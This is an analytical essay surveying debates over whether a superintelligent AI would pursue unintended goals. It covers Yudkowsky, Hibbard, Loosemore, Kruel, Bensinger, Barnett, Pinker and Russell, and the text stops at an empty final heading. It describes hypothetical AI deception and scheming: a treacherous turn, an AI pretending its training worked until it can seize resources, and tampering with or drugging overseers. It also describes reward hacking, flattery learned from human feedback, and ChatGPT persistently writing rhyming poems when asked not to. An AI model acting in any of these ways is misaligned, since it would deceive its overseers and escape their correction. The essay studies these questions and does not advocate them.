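Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, illustrates the difference with an old story about the US Army, which he could not trace to a source. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then correctly sorted 100 new photographs, but when the Pentagon ran its own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. This seems stupid only because we know the researchers wanted to detect tanks. Someone who wanted to detect cloudy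 days could have used the same photographs, and then learning to recognise tanks would have been the mistake.

Labels alone can't determine which rule a network learns. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible black-and-white pictures of four pixels, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If you label ten of the pictures, 2⁶ = 64 of those ways still agree with every label, because each of the other six pictures could go in either group. Yudkowsky considers pictures 256 pixels on a side. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ of these, and 2 to the power of *that* number of ways to sort them, so a huge number of rules would still fit any realistic set of labels. The network's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to favour some rules over others, determines which of these it learns, and this bias may not match what its trainers had in mind.

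A superintelligent machine on Hibbard's plan would therefore keep its knowledge of the world, in which human faces and tiny smileys are obviously different things, separate from the classifier that decides what earns reward. Improving that knowledge does not correct the classifier. Yudkowsky (2006) had written in an earlier email that "The AI *is* the code", and he thought Hibbard was instead picturing a machine that reads its code and hands it back if the results look foolish. The machine could know that its designers never meant to reward smileys and still make them, just as an accountant may knowingly use a loophole that Parliament never intended.

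Training might not expose the fault either. A young machine can't make molecular smileys, so its trainers never mark one as wrong. Yudkowsky argued that once the machine can make them, its trainers' frowns will count for little against a vast number of smileys. A reader of *Magical Categories* added that the few smiles a young machine gets from its trainers would be trivial compared with those smileys, so a machine that could foresee them would have a motive for Bostrom's treacherous turn.

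This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't show that the machine would make smileys in particular. Anyone who has read the story can add smileys to the training pictures and label them as wrong. Yudkowsky is more worried about the cases nobody thinks of, including some that people could settle only by arguing about morality. He also thinks the plan would fail even if the classifier classified every face as Hibbard would, because the machine could wire real faces into permanent smiles and start copying them.

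By 2004 Hibbard had replaced the hard-wired classifier with one that kept learning, guided by people's agreement, and he reasonably wanted Yudkowsky to criticise that version. For a fair test, he said, the machine should recognise emotions as accurately as any human, give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy ones. Yudkowsky declined to go through the list. He thought the new design had the same flaw, because the machine could fill the world with tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" and count that as agreement.

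### The error Hibbard admitted

Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) accepted that his plan had a different fault, which was that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the smileys, but he called that argument moot.

The concession matters more than the smiley faces. The machine Hibbard now describes can recognise satisfied humans perfectly well, and it produces them by the easiest route, so nobody can dismiss it as too stupid to recognise its target.

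A correspondent had made a similar point in 2006, predicting that such a machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered that not all happiness is drug-induced ecstasy. That is true, but a machine able to alter people at will could presumably produce the better kind of happiness in the same way.

### Loosemore's two kinds of machine

The psychologist Gary Marcus described a similar machine in the *New Yorker* in 2012, an all-powerful computer that maximises human pleasure by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) gave the machine its nickname and revived Hibbard's objection. If a person proposed to make humanity happy by forcibly rewiring everyone's brain, most of us would question their sanity. Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it proposes the same thing.

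He blames a style of design he calls *canonical logical AI*. In such a machine, each basic element of knowledge stands for something definite in the world, and rules of logic combine the elements into statements. A separate system holds the machine's goals, which are statements of the same kind, breaks them into smaller goals, and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. If a top-level goal statement is wrong, nothing else in the machine can outweigh it.

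His alternative is *swarm relaxation intelligence*, in which a single element may mean nothing by itself. The elements keep adjusting to one another to satisfy many weak constraints, and no single constraint is decisive. Goals would work the same way. For a nanny of this type, the dopamine drip would satisfy the constraint that happy people have plenty of dopamine. But the nanny would reject the plan because it conflicts with many other constraints, such as that happy people see their friends, go for walks, and aren't terrified of the nanny.

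Loosemore counts no working examples of the first type at anything like human level, and about seven billion of the second, all of them humans. That is a good reason to think the second type can be intelligent, but a weaker reason to think it is safe, since some humans commit murder.

Loosemore also thinks engineers could add *checking code*, which compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this "an extremely good idea", but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore wanted to know why it would do this before asking whether it could. Yudkowsky has in mind a machine that must get as much approval as possible, whereas Loosemore's must get approval before it acts. Loosemore's instruction is harder to abuse, though somebody still has to define what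 counts as asking and as approval.

### The doctrine of logical infallibility

Loosemore mainly objects that the Nanny contradicts itself. Its programmers tell it that its reasoning sometimes goes wrong and that the drip is an obvious example. For the story to continue, the Nanny has to reply that it doesn't care. Loosemore concludes that its designers must have given it a *doctrine of logical infallibility*: once it has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may be wrong, however strong the evidence.

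But a superintelligent machine would know that many of its concepts have vague edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short, so its conclusion can depend on where it stopped. It would therefore know that it was fallible while acting as if it weren't, and Loosemore thinks no coherent system could tolerate that contradiction. He expects the machine to resolve it by turning itself into a swarm relaxation intelligence and making its checking code as secure as it can. For this reason, he says, "even the worst-designed" logical AI will never become a menace. He thinks the same contradiction rules out Omohundro's drives.

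In the 2014 abstract, Loosemore predicts that the machine would "spontaneously self-modify to make itself safe". He is more cautious in the abstract of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version he posted on a forum in 2015. There he writes "less unstable, and (probably) safer", although he keeps the stronger claim in the conclusion.

The forum version also contains a better argument. If the Nanny ignores overwhelming evidence of error when it plans the drip, it has probably done so for its "entire childhood", so it is hard to see how it became superintelligent. Loosemore adds that logical AI may be too inflexible even to reach the stage of discussing its own redesign, in which case it could never threaten anyone.

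So on his view, a machine with this fault is either intelligent enough to repair itself or not intelligent enough to be dangerous. But a machine could be intelligent enough to be dangerous and still have no reason to think it needs repair.

### Doubting a belief and doubting a goal

Loosemore's critics were mostly thinking of that third machine. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion of his essay, one of them agrees that the doctrine is "completely crazy" but denies that Yudkowsky believes it. The Nanny can listen to the protests, accept that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, and even predict that people will be very unhappy in the seconds before the drip takes effect. None of this gives it a reason to stop, because its goal was never to do what its programmers wanted. Rob Bensinger had made much the same point in a 2013 essay.

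Another critic suggested that *goal infallibility* would be a better name. Suppose the Nanny's goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a stored sample as closely as possible. It can accept that it may be wrong about chemistry and take any amount of advice on how to match the sample. But telling it about true happiness or human rights won't show that it has misunderstood its goal, because its goal doesn't include them.

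A machine like this could have worked well early in its development. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it would correct mistakes that got in the way of its goal but keep the goal itself. It would use evidence about what its makers really wanted only to predict what they would do next.

Loosemore replied that the doctrine was only a label for behaviour his opponents openly predicted. A critic then distinguished two versions of it. In the first, the machine does something dumb because it thinks it is right. In the second, it realises the thing is dumb but can't help doing it. Loosemore said he meant something close to the second, but his contradiction belongs to the first, where the machine knows that it can err and also believes that it can't. A machine that knows its *makers* erred and carries on regardless doesn't contradict itself.

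Loosemore's stronger answer is about design. Whether the dopamine drip is an error depends on how the machine stores its goal. If the goal is a chemical sample, the drip is a correct solution. But if the goal is to make people happy, with "happy" defined by the machine's general knowledge of the world, the drip is a blunder, and a competent machine would catch it like any other. The Nanny goes wrong because its designers have separated its goal from its knowledge, which Loosemore considers bad design. He would give the final goal no special status and rely on many contextual constraints to keep the machine on course. One of his supporters compared a machine with this separation to a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a button on the dashboard. Engineers could build such a car, but it would take extra work and they would have no reason to.

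A machine can know all about happiness and still pursue the wrong goal. It also knows about smiles, dopamine and what people tell their doctors, and its designers have to connect the goal to happiness rather than to one of these. Letting the machine revise its goal as it learns doesn't help much, because the designers can also get the revision procedure wrong.

Muehlhauser and Helm, whom Loosemore attacks, agree with him that some bad designs keep a machine weak. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), they concede that an agent may hijack its own reward function, and may then never become superintelligent because, like AIXI, it doesn't model itself. They therefore assume a different design, whose utility function values states of affairs in the world. To rule out the Nanny, Loosemore needs to show that a wrong goal always comes with bad reasoning, but his argument only covers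 machines that have both.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual argument for AI as an existential risk relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". They reduce that argument to two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise requires *general* intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to think about which goals are worth pursuing. The second requires *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it keeps the same meaning, they think at least one premise is false.

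Bostrom can reply that he uses the instrumental sense throughout. The question is then whether skill at finding means to one's ends is enough to take control away from humans. That skill would have to be very broad, covering at least science, strategy and persuasion. To persuade people, the machine would need to understand how they argue about which goals are worth having, and it could presumably follow those arguments as well as anyone. Müller and Cannon might say it would be strange if such a machine never applied those arguments to its own goals.

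The machine might apply them without changing at all. A con man can understand a sermon on honesty, see that it describes him exactly, and use lines from it in his next swindle. Whether a machine would be like him depends on how people build it.

Müller and Cannon accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, although they would not expect such a machine to be superintelligent.

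### What neural networks change

Loosemore wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet built a swarm relaxation system, only parts of one, such as neural networks. Companies now build general-purpose AI models almost entirely out of neural networks. These models don't quite fit his description, because a language model works out each word in a fixed series of steps, while the elements in a swarm relaxation system keep adjusting to one another. But they are much closer to his second type than to his first. A model's knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, few of which mean anything individually, and nobody has written a list of goal statements into it.

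Current chatbots support Loosemore's side in one respect. Asked how to make everyone happy, a chatbot is very unlikely to recommend a compulsory dopamine drip, and it can explain what would be wrong with one. Yudkowsky described the real problem as communicating the boundaries of a concept like "good" to a machine. A model trained on a large share of what people have written learns those boundaries far better than a classifier trained only on photographs of faces. But Yudkowsky never claimed that a superintelligence would fail to understand us. A chatbot's sensible answer is evidence that it has the concept of happiness, but weaker evidence about what drives its behaviour when it acts.

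But the way companies train these models looks a lot like Hibbard's plan. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which answers they will prefer. Its scores then serve as the reward for training the model. This restores the separation that Loosemore wanted to remove, because the scoring network's representation of a good answer may be much cruder than the model's. The model can learn to write answers that score well without being good, for example by flattering the reader.

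*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Hibbard and Loosemore about the thought experiments, since a machine that reduces happiness to a count of smileys hardly seems intelligent. But it cites *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward without achieving the intended goal, as a sign that badly specified goals are a real problem.

Loosemore expected swarm relaxation systems to be "inherently stable". Flattery in today's networks doesn't refute him, because it is a minor fault and these networks are not exactly what he had in mind. But it does show that a machine whose knowledge is spread across a network can still learn the wrong behavior from a badly chosen reward.

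Yudkowsky's smiley-face superintelligence keeps its classifier and still gets its reward from it, but today's language models usually run without the network that scored them in training, and keep only the tendencies that earned high scores. Such a model might now pursue high scores, what its trainers wanted, or something else that happened to go along with both during training. All three would have looked the same to the trainers, so researchers have to test the model in a situation where they lead to different behaviour.

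## Kruel and Bensinger on whether a dangerous AI must work as intended

Alexander Kruel doubts that an AI with an unintended goal could ever become clever enough to be dangerous. His main reason is that building something that can outsmart people is so difficult that only engineers who got almost everything right could do it, and they would have got the goal right too. Loosemore had earlier reached a similar conclusion because he thought such an AI would be too confused to grow powerful.

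Kruel set out the argument in 2013, in the comments under *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Rob Bensinger's essay criticising Loosemore. Kruel expected AI to lead to catastrophes, and he thought people might be able to cause human extinction with AI well short of superhuman intelligence. But he rejected the idea of a "dumb superintelligence", a machine that is brilliant at everything except the job its makers gave it.

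### Kruel's ten steps

The argument, slightly shortened, runs as follows.

1. Superhuman intelligence, reached by a "seed" AI that improves itself, is a very small target and leaves very little room for error.
2. Intelligently designed systems do not behave intelligently as an unintended consequence.
3. So an AI can outsmart people only if people intend to build one that can, and succeed.
4. Intelligence is useful because it lets a system hit smaller targets in larger and less structured spaces.
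5. To take over the world, a system would have to hit a lot of small targets in very large, unstructured spaces.
6. The first AIs will almost all be ones that humans designed, not random picks from the space of possible minds.
7. So the purpose of an AI will very likely come from humans.
8. Building an AI that uses its intelligence on every question is easier than building one that uses it only on some.
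9. So an AI capable of step 5 will very likely not be confused about its purpose, unless somebody wanted it to be.
10. Therefore almost the only dangerous AIs will be those that malicious people deliberately design to be dangerous.

Kruel supports step 2 with the example of Mathematica, a program for doing mathematics. He argues that it won't prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, unless someone has programmed it to. His reason is that unintended consequences are mostly chaotic, and chaotic behavior doesn't produce proofs.

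Kruel supports step 4 by comparing less intelligent software with more intelligent software. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run, needs very exact input, while Apple's voice assistant Siri accepts many phrasings of the same request. The more intelligent the system, the less precise its users have to be. He defends step 8 by arguing that an AI that misread its own purpose would have to stop using, for that one question, its ability to get exact meaning from vague language. Kruel thinks this would take its makers extra work, since they would have to restrict the AI and give it some other way of learning what they wanted.

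Kruel also supposes that taking over the world requires solving at least N problems. An AI that took over by mistake would have to solve all N correctly to do something stupid. He asks whether people are more likely to build that AI or one that fails at the stupid thing because it does other stupid things as well.

### The AI that can't choose a chair

Kruel goes further in one of his notes and claims that a poorly designed AI would do nothing at all. Suppose somebody asks an AI to produce a chair. It has to know how big the chair should be and what to make it from, or else how to choose from an infinite number of possible chairs. If its goal is badly designed and the AI can't refine that goal, Kruel thinks it will either not know what to do or fail to settle on an answer before the heat death of the universe. Although it runs, it couldn't even decide to acquire more computers, because for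 all it knows that might conflict with its purpose.

Some badly designed machines would fail like this, but only those whose goals are too vague to rank the options. A wrong goal can still be precise. If an engineer asks an ordinary optimisation program for the cheapest object that will hold 100 kilograms at a height of 45 centimetres, it will return something like an upturned crate, despite the missing backrest. If two crates cost the same, it will take whichever it found first. The literal robot's goal of having as few objects on the floor as possible leaves out nearly everything the managers care about, which makes it easier to act on because the robot has less to weigh up.

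### The genie that doesn't care

Bensinger's essay begins with somebody who summons a superintelligence, wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. The summoner tries to prove that this can't have happened. He argues that an AI that misunderstood him or was too weak to grant the wish wouldn't be superintelligent, and that nobody built this one to hate him. He overlooks the possibility that the AI understood what he meant and didn't care.

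Bensinger argues that telling the AI to work out what we mean and do that doesn't avoid the problem, because programmers have to write the seed AI before there is a superintelligence to ask for help. They have to give the seed some description of what it should become. If that description is slightly wrong, the finished machine may understand the error exactly but will have no reason to correct it. Finding code that makes an AI reliably care about its programmers' true intentions would solve the problem, but it wouldn't show that the problem never existed.

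Bensinger then objected to Kruel that "working as intended" is not all-or-nothing. Programmers have wishes, many of them unstated, as well as written objectives, and their code may match neither. A device can satisfy some of these and fail others, and every device that has failed to work as intended still had some of the properties its makers wanted. For example, a fridge that electrocutes its owner can still keep food cold.

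He also denied that hitting one small target shows that you can hit the others. People can write good software, but they can't write down everything that people value, and their skill at programming doesn't give them that ability.

Kruel had asked how an AI could make itself superhumanly powerful if it was still making mistakes like those of autocorrect, which sometimes replaces an innocent word with a rude one. Bensinger answered that this is a mistake only by human standards. If a machine's final goal were to produce exactly what today's autocorrect produces, it would never improve the program, because better corrections would no longer match that output. Another commenter imagined a program that uses Newton's laws to track a tennis ball and move a racket. It calculates the ball's path perfectly but moves the racket out of the way because somebody wrote "do not hit" by accident, so improving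 its physics would only make it miss more reliably.

### Testing the steps

Step 1 is doubtful, because a small target is hard to hit only if you get few attempts. Bensinger thinks a seed AI could start out clumsy. If it is slightly better than people at improving AI, each improvement helps with the next. But he thinks the same process would not improve its goal, because an AI can test its beliefs against the world but has no similar test for its goal. Bad laboratory results would show the AI that it was wrong about chemistry, but if it was wrong about what people value, it would still get what it was aiming at and see no sign of a mistake.

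This also weakens Kruel's argument about the N problems. Suppose a team makes 100 mistakes, of which 99 make the AI worse at its tasks and one gives it a slightly wrong goal. Testing the AI on hard problems might lead the team to fix all 99 but miss the mistake in the goal. Solving all N problems is therefore strong evidence that the AI's reasoning is sound, but weaker evidence that its goal is right. It is still some evidence, because a team careful enough to find the 99 is more likely than a sloppy one to find the hundredth.

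Kruel is right in step 2 that great ability seldom appears by accident, at least in software that people write line by line. But in Bensinger's account, the engineers deliberately built a very capable machine, and only its goal was unintended. Step 3 can therefore be true without supporting Kruel's argument. A company that wants an AI to do better science than any human is trying to build something able to outsmart humans, even if the company doesn't want to be outsmarted.

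Step 2 is also weaker for systems that nobody writes line by line. Natural selection produced human intelligence without intending anything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, points out in a technical agenda that people who learn what sex is "for" don't then decide that contraception is abhorrent. Kruel could reply that evolution isn't an engineer, but people who train a neural network are partly in evolution's position, because they choose what to reward and don't write the skills that result. Researchers have since tested whether a trained agent can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal.

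Kruel also argued for step 3 by claiming that something no better than humans at preventing errors is not an existential risk, and that humans would have to become dramatically better at preventing errors themselves to build something better. He concluded that people that careful would not destroy the world through human error. Both premises are weak. A commenter pointed out that asteroids and supervolcanoes are no good at preventing errors and could still kill us. And fallible people already build tools that beat any human at catching certain kinds of error. A spell-checker can find every misspelling in a letter, though it can't judge whether the letter should be sent.

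Steps 4 and 5 still hold, but they concern taking over the world, not every way of doing serious harm. Bensinger agrees that a machine would have to be extremely competent to overpower humanity, and he does not suggest in his reply that the clumsy robot could do it.

Step 6 also holds. Nobody is going to pick a mind at random from the huge range of possible minds. Some arguments for AI risk make the common mistake of inferring that the first powerful AI will probably want nothing we would recognise, because that is true of most possible minds. Whether human designers will tend to produce good goals is a separate question, as it was for the orthogonality thesis. Step 7 is true if "purpose" means the purpose the AI's makers had in mind, but what the AI will pursue remains an open question.

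Steps 8 and 9 of Kruel's argument are stronger than his opponents usually admit. An AI that understands fuzzy language in general will probably understand instructions about its own purpose. Bensinger agrees, and even says that the genie should understand your wish better than you do. But the AI can misbehave without suspending this ability, and can use it to predict what people will do when they discover the misbehavior.

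The gap is between steps 9 and 10, where the argument moves from an AI that *isn't confused* about its purpose to an AI that *pursues* it. Kruel granted that step 10 doesn't follow if the AI doesn't care to learn what it is supposed to do, but replied that there are good reasons for an AI made by humans to care. He argued that it must already care about having accurate beliefs to work at all, and about making plans and not getting caught to overpower humanity. He asked why it should be harder to make it care about what humans mean.

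An AI with the wrong final goal would still want accurate beliefs and good plans, because these are instrumental goals. Doing what humans mean helps with far fewer goals. It does help an AI that depends on people for its electricity and could lose it by annoying them, so that AI would have a reason to be obliging for as long as it was dependent.

### When would software stop doing what people mean?

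Kruel's best challenge is separate from the ten steps. He wrote that present-day software is better than earlier software at understanding what people mean and at doing it, and that each of the next two generations will be better still. Yet his opponents expect this series to end in software that is superhumanly good at understanding what people mean but "catastrophically worse than all previous generations" at doing it, and he asked what happens in between.

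Several people replied that nothing has to change, because no software has ever cared what anyone meant. They said programmers do the caring, and test each new feature until it works as intended. Kruel asked what the word "care" adds. If he wants a list of Fibonacci numbers and a program prints one, he argued, it does what he wants. That seems right for a program that only prints Fibonacci numbers. But the difference between caring what someone meant and just doing what they want matters when a system meets a situation its makers never tested, because two systems that have behaved identically until then can do different things.

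Another critic said that no realistic series of updates to Google Maps would end in a program that models its users and adopts their goals. Someone else suggested that advertising might produce one, since advertisers profit from modelling what people want and delivering it, but added that "want" here means "will click on and hopefully buy". That suggests one answer to Kruel. Software can get steadily better at predicting people while its makers improve it by a measure that gradually diverges from what users mean, without any single version marking the point where it stops serving their goals.

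A comment on Bensinger's essay gives a more alarming answer, a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn. Suppose people train an AI by pressing a reward button whenever it behaves morally, and it comes to value the button itself. It then has a motive to behave well, and to claim that the training has worked, until it is clever enough to turn all the available matter into reward-button circuitry. Its abilities might improve smoothly throughout, but at some point it would no longer need the people.

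Kruel expected his opponents to give a different reply, that there would be a sudden jump from narrow programs to a seed AI that could very quickly make itself superhumanly powerful. He wrote that if he accepted this, he and his opponents would be in "full agreement about AI risks". He rejected it, and added that even a seed AI would, for practical reasons, have to find out what it was supposed to do.

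This is a large concession, because none of the ten steps mentions speed. If a fast enough jump could produce a dangerous AI with an unintended goal, then an AI doesn't have to work as intended to be intelligent. Kruel thought we would be protected because we would see many weaker generations first and could correct them. He believed that an AI would at first be too stupid to hide its plans, and that any drive towards power would interfere with its work early enough for people to notice. That is a reasonable position, and AI has arrived in successive generations that huge numbers of people have used. But it depends on people noticing problems and fixing them, and the reward-button AI gives them little to notice once it is clever enough to try to look good.

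### What GPT-4 was evidence of

Ten years after Kruel made his argument about Siri, anyone could ask GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to weigh up a moral dilemma and usually get a sensible answer. Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares, all associated with MIRI, should therefore conclude that alignment is easier than they had thought.

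Barnett says MIRI thought there were two hard problems. One was to get an AI to care about the right thing. The other, which MIRI called *value identification*, was to specify the right thing, by producing a function we can use to judge how good any outcome is. An AI that merely understands human values is not enough for this, because it might lie to us or keep quiet. GPT-4 will tell anyone who asks which outcomes are good, about as reliably as an ordinary person, so Barnett argues that the second problem is well on its way to an adequate solution. Many people misread this claim. Barnett does not say that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

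He has some evidence that MIRI considered it hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about. He also separated getting the objective right from making the AI pursue it, and MIRI worked on both. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at filling cauldrons.

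He reads Bensinger's essay in the same way. The genie is completely devoted to the goal its programmers wrote, but it doesn't care what they meant to write. If that is the danger, being able to specify the goal better should help.

Barnett guesses that MIRI expected computers to understand ordinary language only just before they became dangerous, too late for anyone to use that understanding to make them safe. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Barnett also quotes Bensinger admitting that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language so well so early, before it could match humans in general science, and that this was "an update to some of our models of AI".

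The admission affects Bensinger's own argument against Kruel. He argued that programmers have to choose a seed AI's goal before it understands anything, and he thought that programming an AI to fully understand "Be Friendly!" looked at least as hard as programming it to be friendly. Developers now start with a model that already understands a great deal of what people mean, and train its behaviour afterwards. They still can't ask a superintelligence how to build it, but they can ask a model that roughly understands what kindness is and can't yet overpower them.

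### Yudkowsky's 13,333 bits

In his 2007 story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until the outcome you specify occurs. You use it to try to rescue your elderly mother, who is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept requests in English, so you hold up her photograph and ask for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. You could forbid explosions, but then she might fall out of a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything you would use to judge the result, which means your entire morality.

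Readers often took this story as a prediction that AI would lack common sense. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note at the top rejecting that reading. He pointed out that the device in the story isn't an AI. He said the story was about how complicated human values are, which matters because of what we need a superintelligence to *want*, and that it was never about what a superintelligence could understand.

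Yudkowsky explained the distinction further in a later comment. Suppose describing what you want takes 13,333 bits, or answers to 13,333 yes-or-no questions. (The figure is a stand-in. He says anything between a hundred and a billion would pose approximately the same problem.) A superintelligence would easily get those bits into its *beliefs*, because it needs them to predict what people will say and do. The story is about getting them into its *preferences*. He says that if he had been asked in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict what people would want done about the woman in the building, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes". Elsewhere he compares progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, where good bearings might well be needed but were never the main difficulty.

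This is a good answer to people who think he expected stupid superintelligences, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett, who had already disclaimed that view. Another reader restated Barnett's point in terms of bits, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. According to that summary, if a language model can judge outcomes, we no longer need to get thousands of bits into the AI's preferences one by one, only a short instruction such as "ask the model what is good, and do that".

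One critic replied that "phone a random number and ask whoever answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the alignment problem. Others found the comparison unfair, since a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge. Yudkowsky objected that you can't connect an AI to an abstract function. The function has to exist physically, perhaps as a person pressing a button or a program running on a computer, and a clever enough AI could get better scores by drugging the person or tampering with the program. Barnett expects supervisors to stay in control, partly because checking work tends to be easier than producing it.

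The number of bits may matter less than either side supposed. If an AI's goal were drawn at random, the chance of getting exactly the right 13,333 bits would be 1 in 2¹³³³³, a number with more than 4,000 digits. With only 100 bits, the chance would still be about 1 in 10³⁰, so a random process would almost certainly miss a simple goal too. Training isn't a random draw, so we can't work out the odds from the number of bits alone.

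It is more useful to compare the right goal with the wrong ones that training might produce instead. Once a model has a detailed picture of the world, it takes very little extra information to pick out either the right goal, "what these people want", or a wrong one, "what these people will approve of". Better understanding makes both easier to specify, so it needn't make training more likely to produce the right one.

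### Doing what people ask

Barnett restated his argument about a year later in a form closer to Kruel's question. He wrote that many people who thought about AI safety around 2015 expected us to give an AI a specific goal, which it would then follow rigidly to some disastrous extreme. Language models usually don't behave like this. They understand what users mean and then mostly *do* it. He made the same reply to Yudkowsky, whose distinction between predicting and preferring seems to leave out that the models act on their predictions.

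A model's ordinary helpfulness should count as evidence against Yudkowsky, since everyone would have counted it as evidence for him if the model had consistently understood requests and then carried them out with malicious literalness. In the terms that Jha and colleagues proposed in 2026, this helpfulness is good evidence about Task Reliability but weaker evidence about Takeover Avoidance, because a model that can't take over anything behaves much the same whether or not it would if it could.

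Barnett allowed that Yudkowsky might have meant his warning only for systems far more capable than GPT-4. If so, he said, Yudkowsky should say how capable, and he offered two cases that might count against the theory. In the first, a model matches the top 1% of people at long computer tasks, can work in a variety of remote jobs and pursue goals over several months, and still lets people shut it down or modify it. In the second, AI systems do much of the world's work, including scientific research, and speed up technology so much that shops sell artificial strawberries identical to real ones down to the cells, and we haven't all died. These are fair tests to ask for, but if everyone died in the second, nobody could record the result.

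ChatGPT had already provided a smaller test by behaving in a way that nobody at OpenAI had wanted. For about a year, the writer Gwern asked it every week to write a poem that didn't rhyme. Each time it produced rhyming verses, and when he complained it did so again. Yet it could explain what rhyme was and correctly pick out the rhyming words in its own poem.

Another commenter attributed ChatGPT's rhyming to a lack of intelligence, saying the model lost track of one part of the request, as it did when asked for a list of 20 words with certain repetitions. Gwern disagreed, and tried the same prompt on an older and much less capable OpenAI model that had not been trained on human feedback. It wrote a bad poem about pizza that didn't rhyme, while ChatGPT's poem rhymed throughout. He suspected that the feedback had taught ChatGPT to stick to the kind of poem it could confidently predict people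 would rate highly. He later wondered whether the human raters had simply marked down poems that didn't rhyme.

On either explanation, the case gives Kruel one example of what he had asked for, a newer generation of software that understood more than its predecessor but was worse at doing what the user meant. It is only one narrow failure in a model that was far more helpful overall, and unwanted rhymes are harmless. But the failure was also very easy to notice. Gwern reported hundreds of examples to OpenAI, and later in 2024 ChatGPT was still making the mistake about half the time.

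## The claim that competent engineers would not build a dangerous machine

Kruel's case came to depend on people noticing faults in an AI and correcting them. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun think engineers do this routinely. They think an AI that could threaten humanity would have to be so badly engineered that nobody competent would release it. Stuart Russell largely agrees with them about what good engineering is, but denies that AI researchers practise it.

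### Pinker's brakes

In a recorded conversation with Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), Pinker divides disaster stories about AI into two kinds. In the first, the machine seeks power. Pinker says this confuses intelligence with dominance, which go together in humans only because humans evolved by competing for resources and mates. He also says a complicated system doesn't have to protect itself. His iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings.

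In the second kind of story, a machine does terrible harm as a side effect of pursuing one goal. For example, a machine told to cure cancer gives everybody tumours so that it can experiment on them. Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting", because even a car is designed with more than one goal in mind. Its makers want it to get from A to B quickly, but they also fit brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. The stories work only if the designers are foolish enough to give an untested machine control of the planet's infrastructure, and the supposedly intelligent machine is foolish enough to ignore everything except its one goal. Pinker thinks avoiding such idiocies is what intelligence consists of, not an extra safeguard.

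Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because a machine has to combine them into a single ranking before it can choose. Suppose a taxi's route planner considers both time and money, and counts each minute as 50p. A 20-minute route costing £12 comes to £22, and a 30-minute route costing £8 comes to £23, so it picks the first because the total is cheaper. It would do so even if that route passed a school as children were coming out, because its score has no term for children. The designers can add one, but Russell thinks that a list of a thousand terms would probably leave out a million others. For example, nobody lists the colour of the sky among the things people value, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes.

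He has also put this more mathematically, in a passage that *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a machine controls, the machine will often set the others to extreme values. This doesn't always happen, because the machine has a reason to change a variable outside the objective only if doing so helps with one the objective includes. If running a warehouse robot's motors hotter gets one more box onto the shelves, and its objective doesn't include heat, it will run them as hot as they can go.

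Pinker accepts the orthogonality thesis, which makes it hard for him to treat good goals as part of intelligence. A machine that sacrifices nine of its ten goals to the tenth is incompetent, but a machine that balances all ten perfectly could still lack an eleventh that people care about, and more intelligence wouldn't supply it. Pinker agrees that a very powerful optimiser with a single goal would be a menace, and calling it unintelligent, as he does, wouldn't make it less dangerous.

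He has a better argument about the limits of planning. People react unpredictably, and a machine can learn about the physical world only as fast as its experiments run. The complexity that prevents testers from foreseeing every failure would also prevent the machine from outwitting everybody. This is a strong objection to stories in which every step of the machine's plan works the first time, but a weaker one when the machine can make mistakes and try again, since it then needn't foresee everything to do a lot of damage.

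### Fetching the coffee

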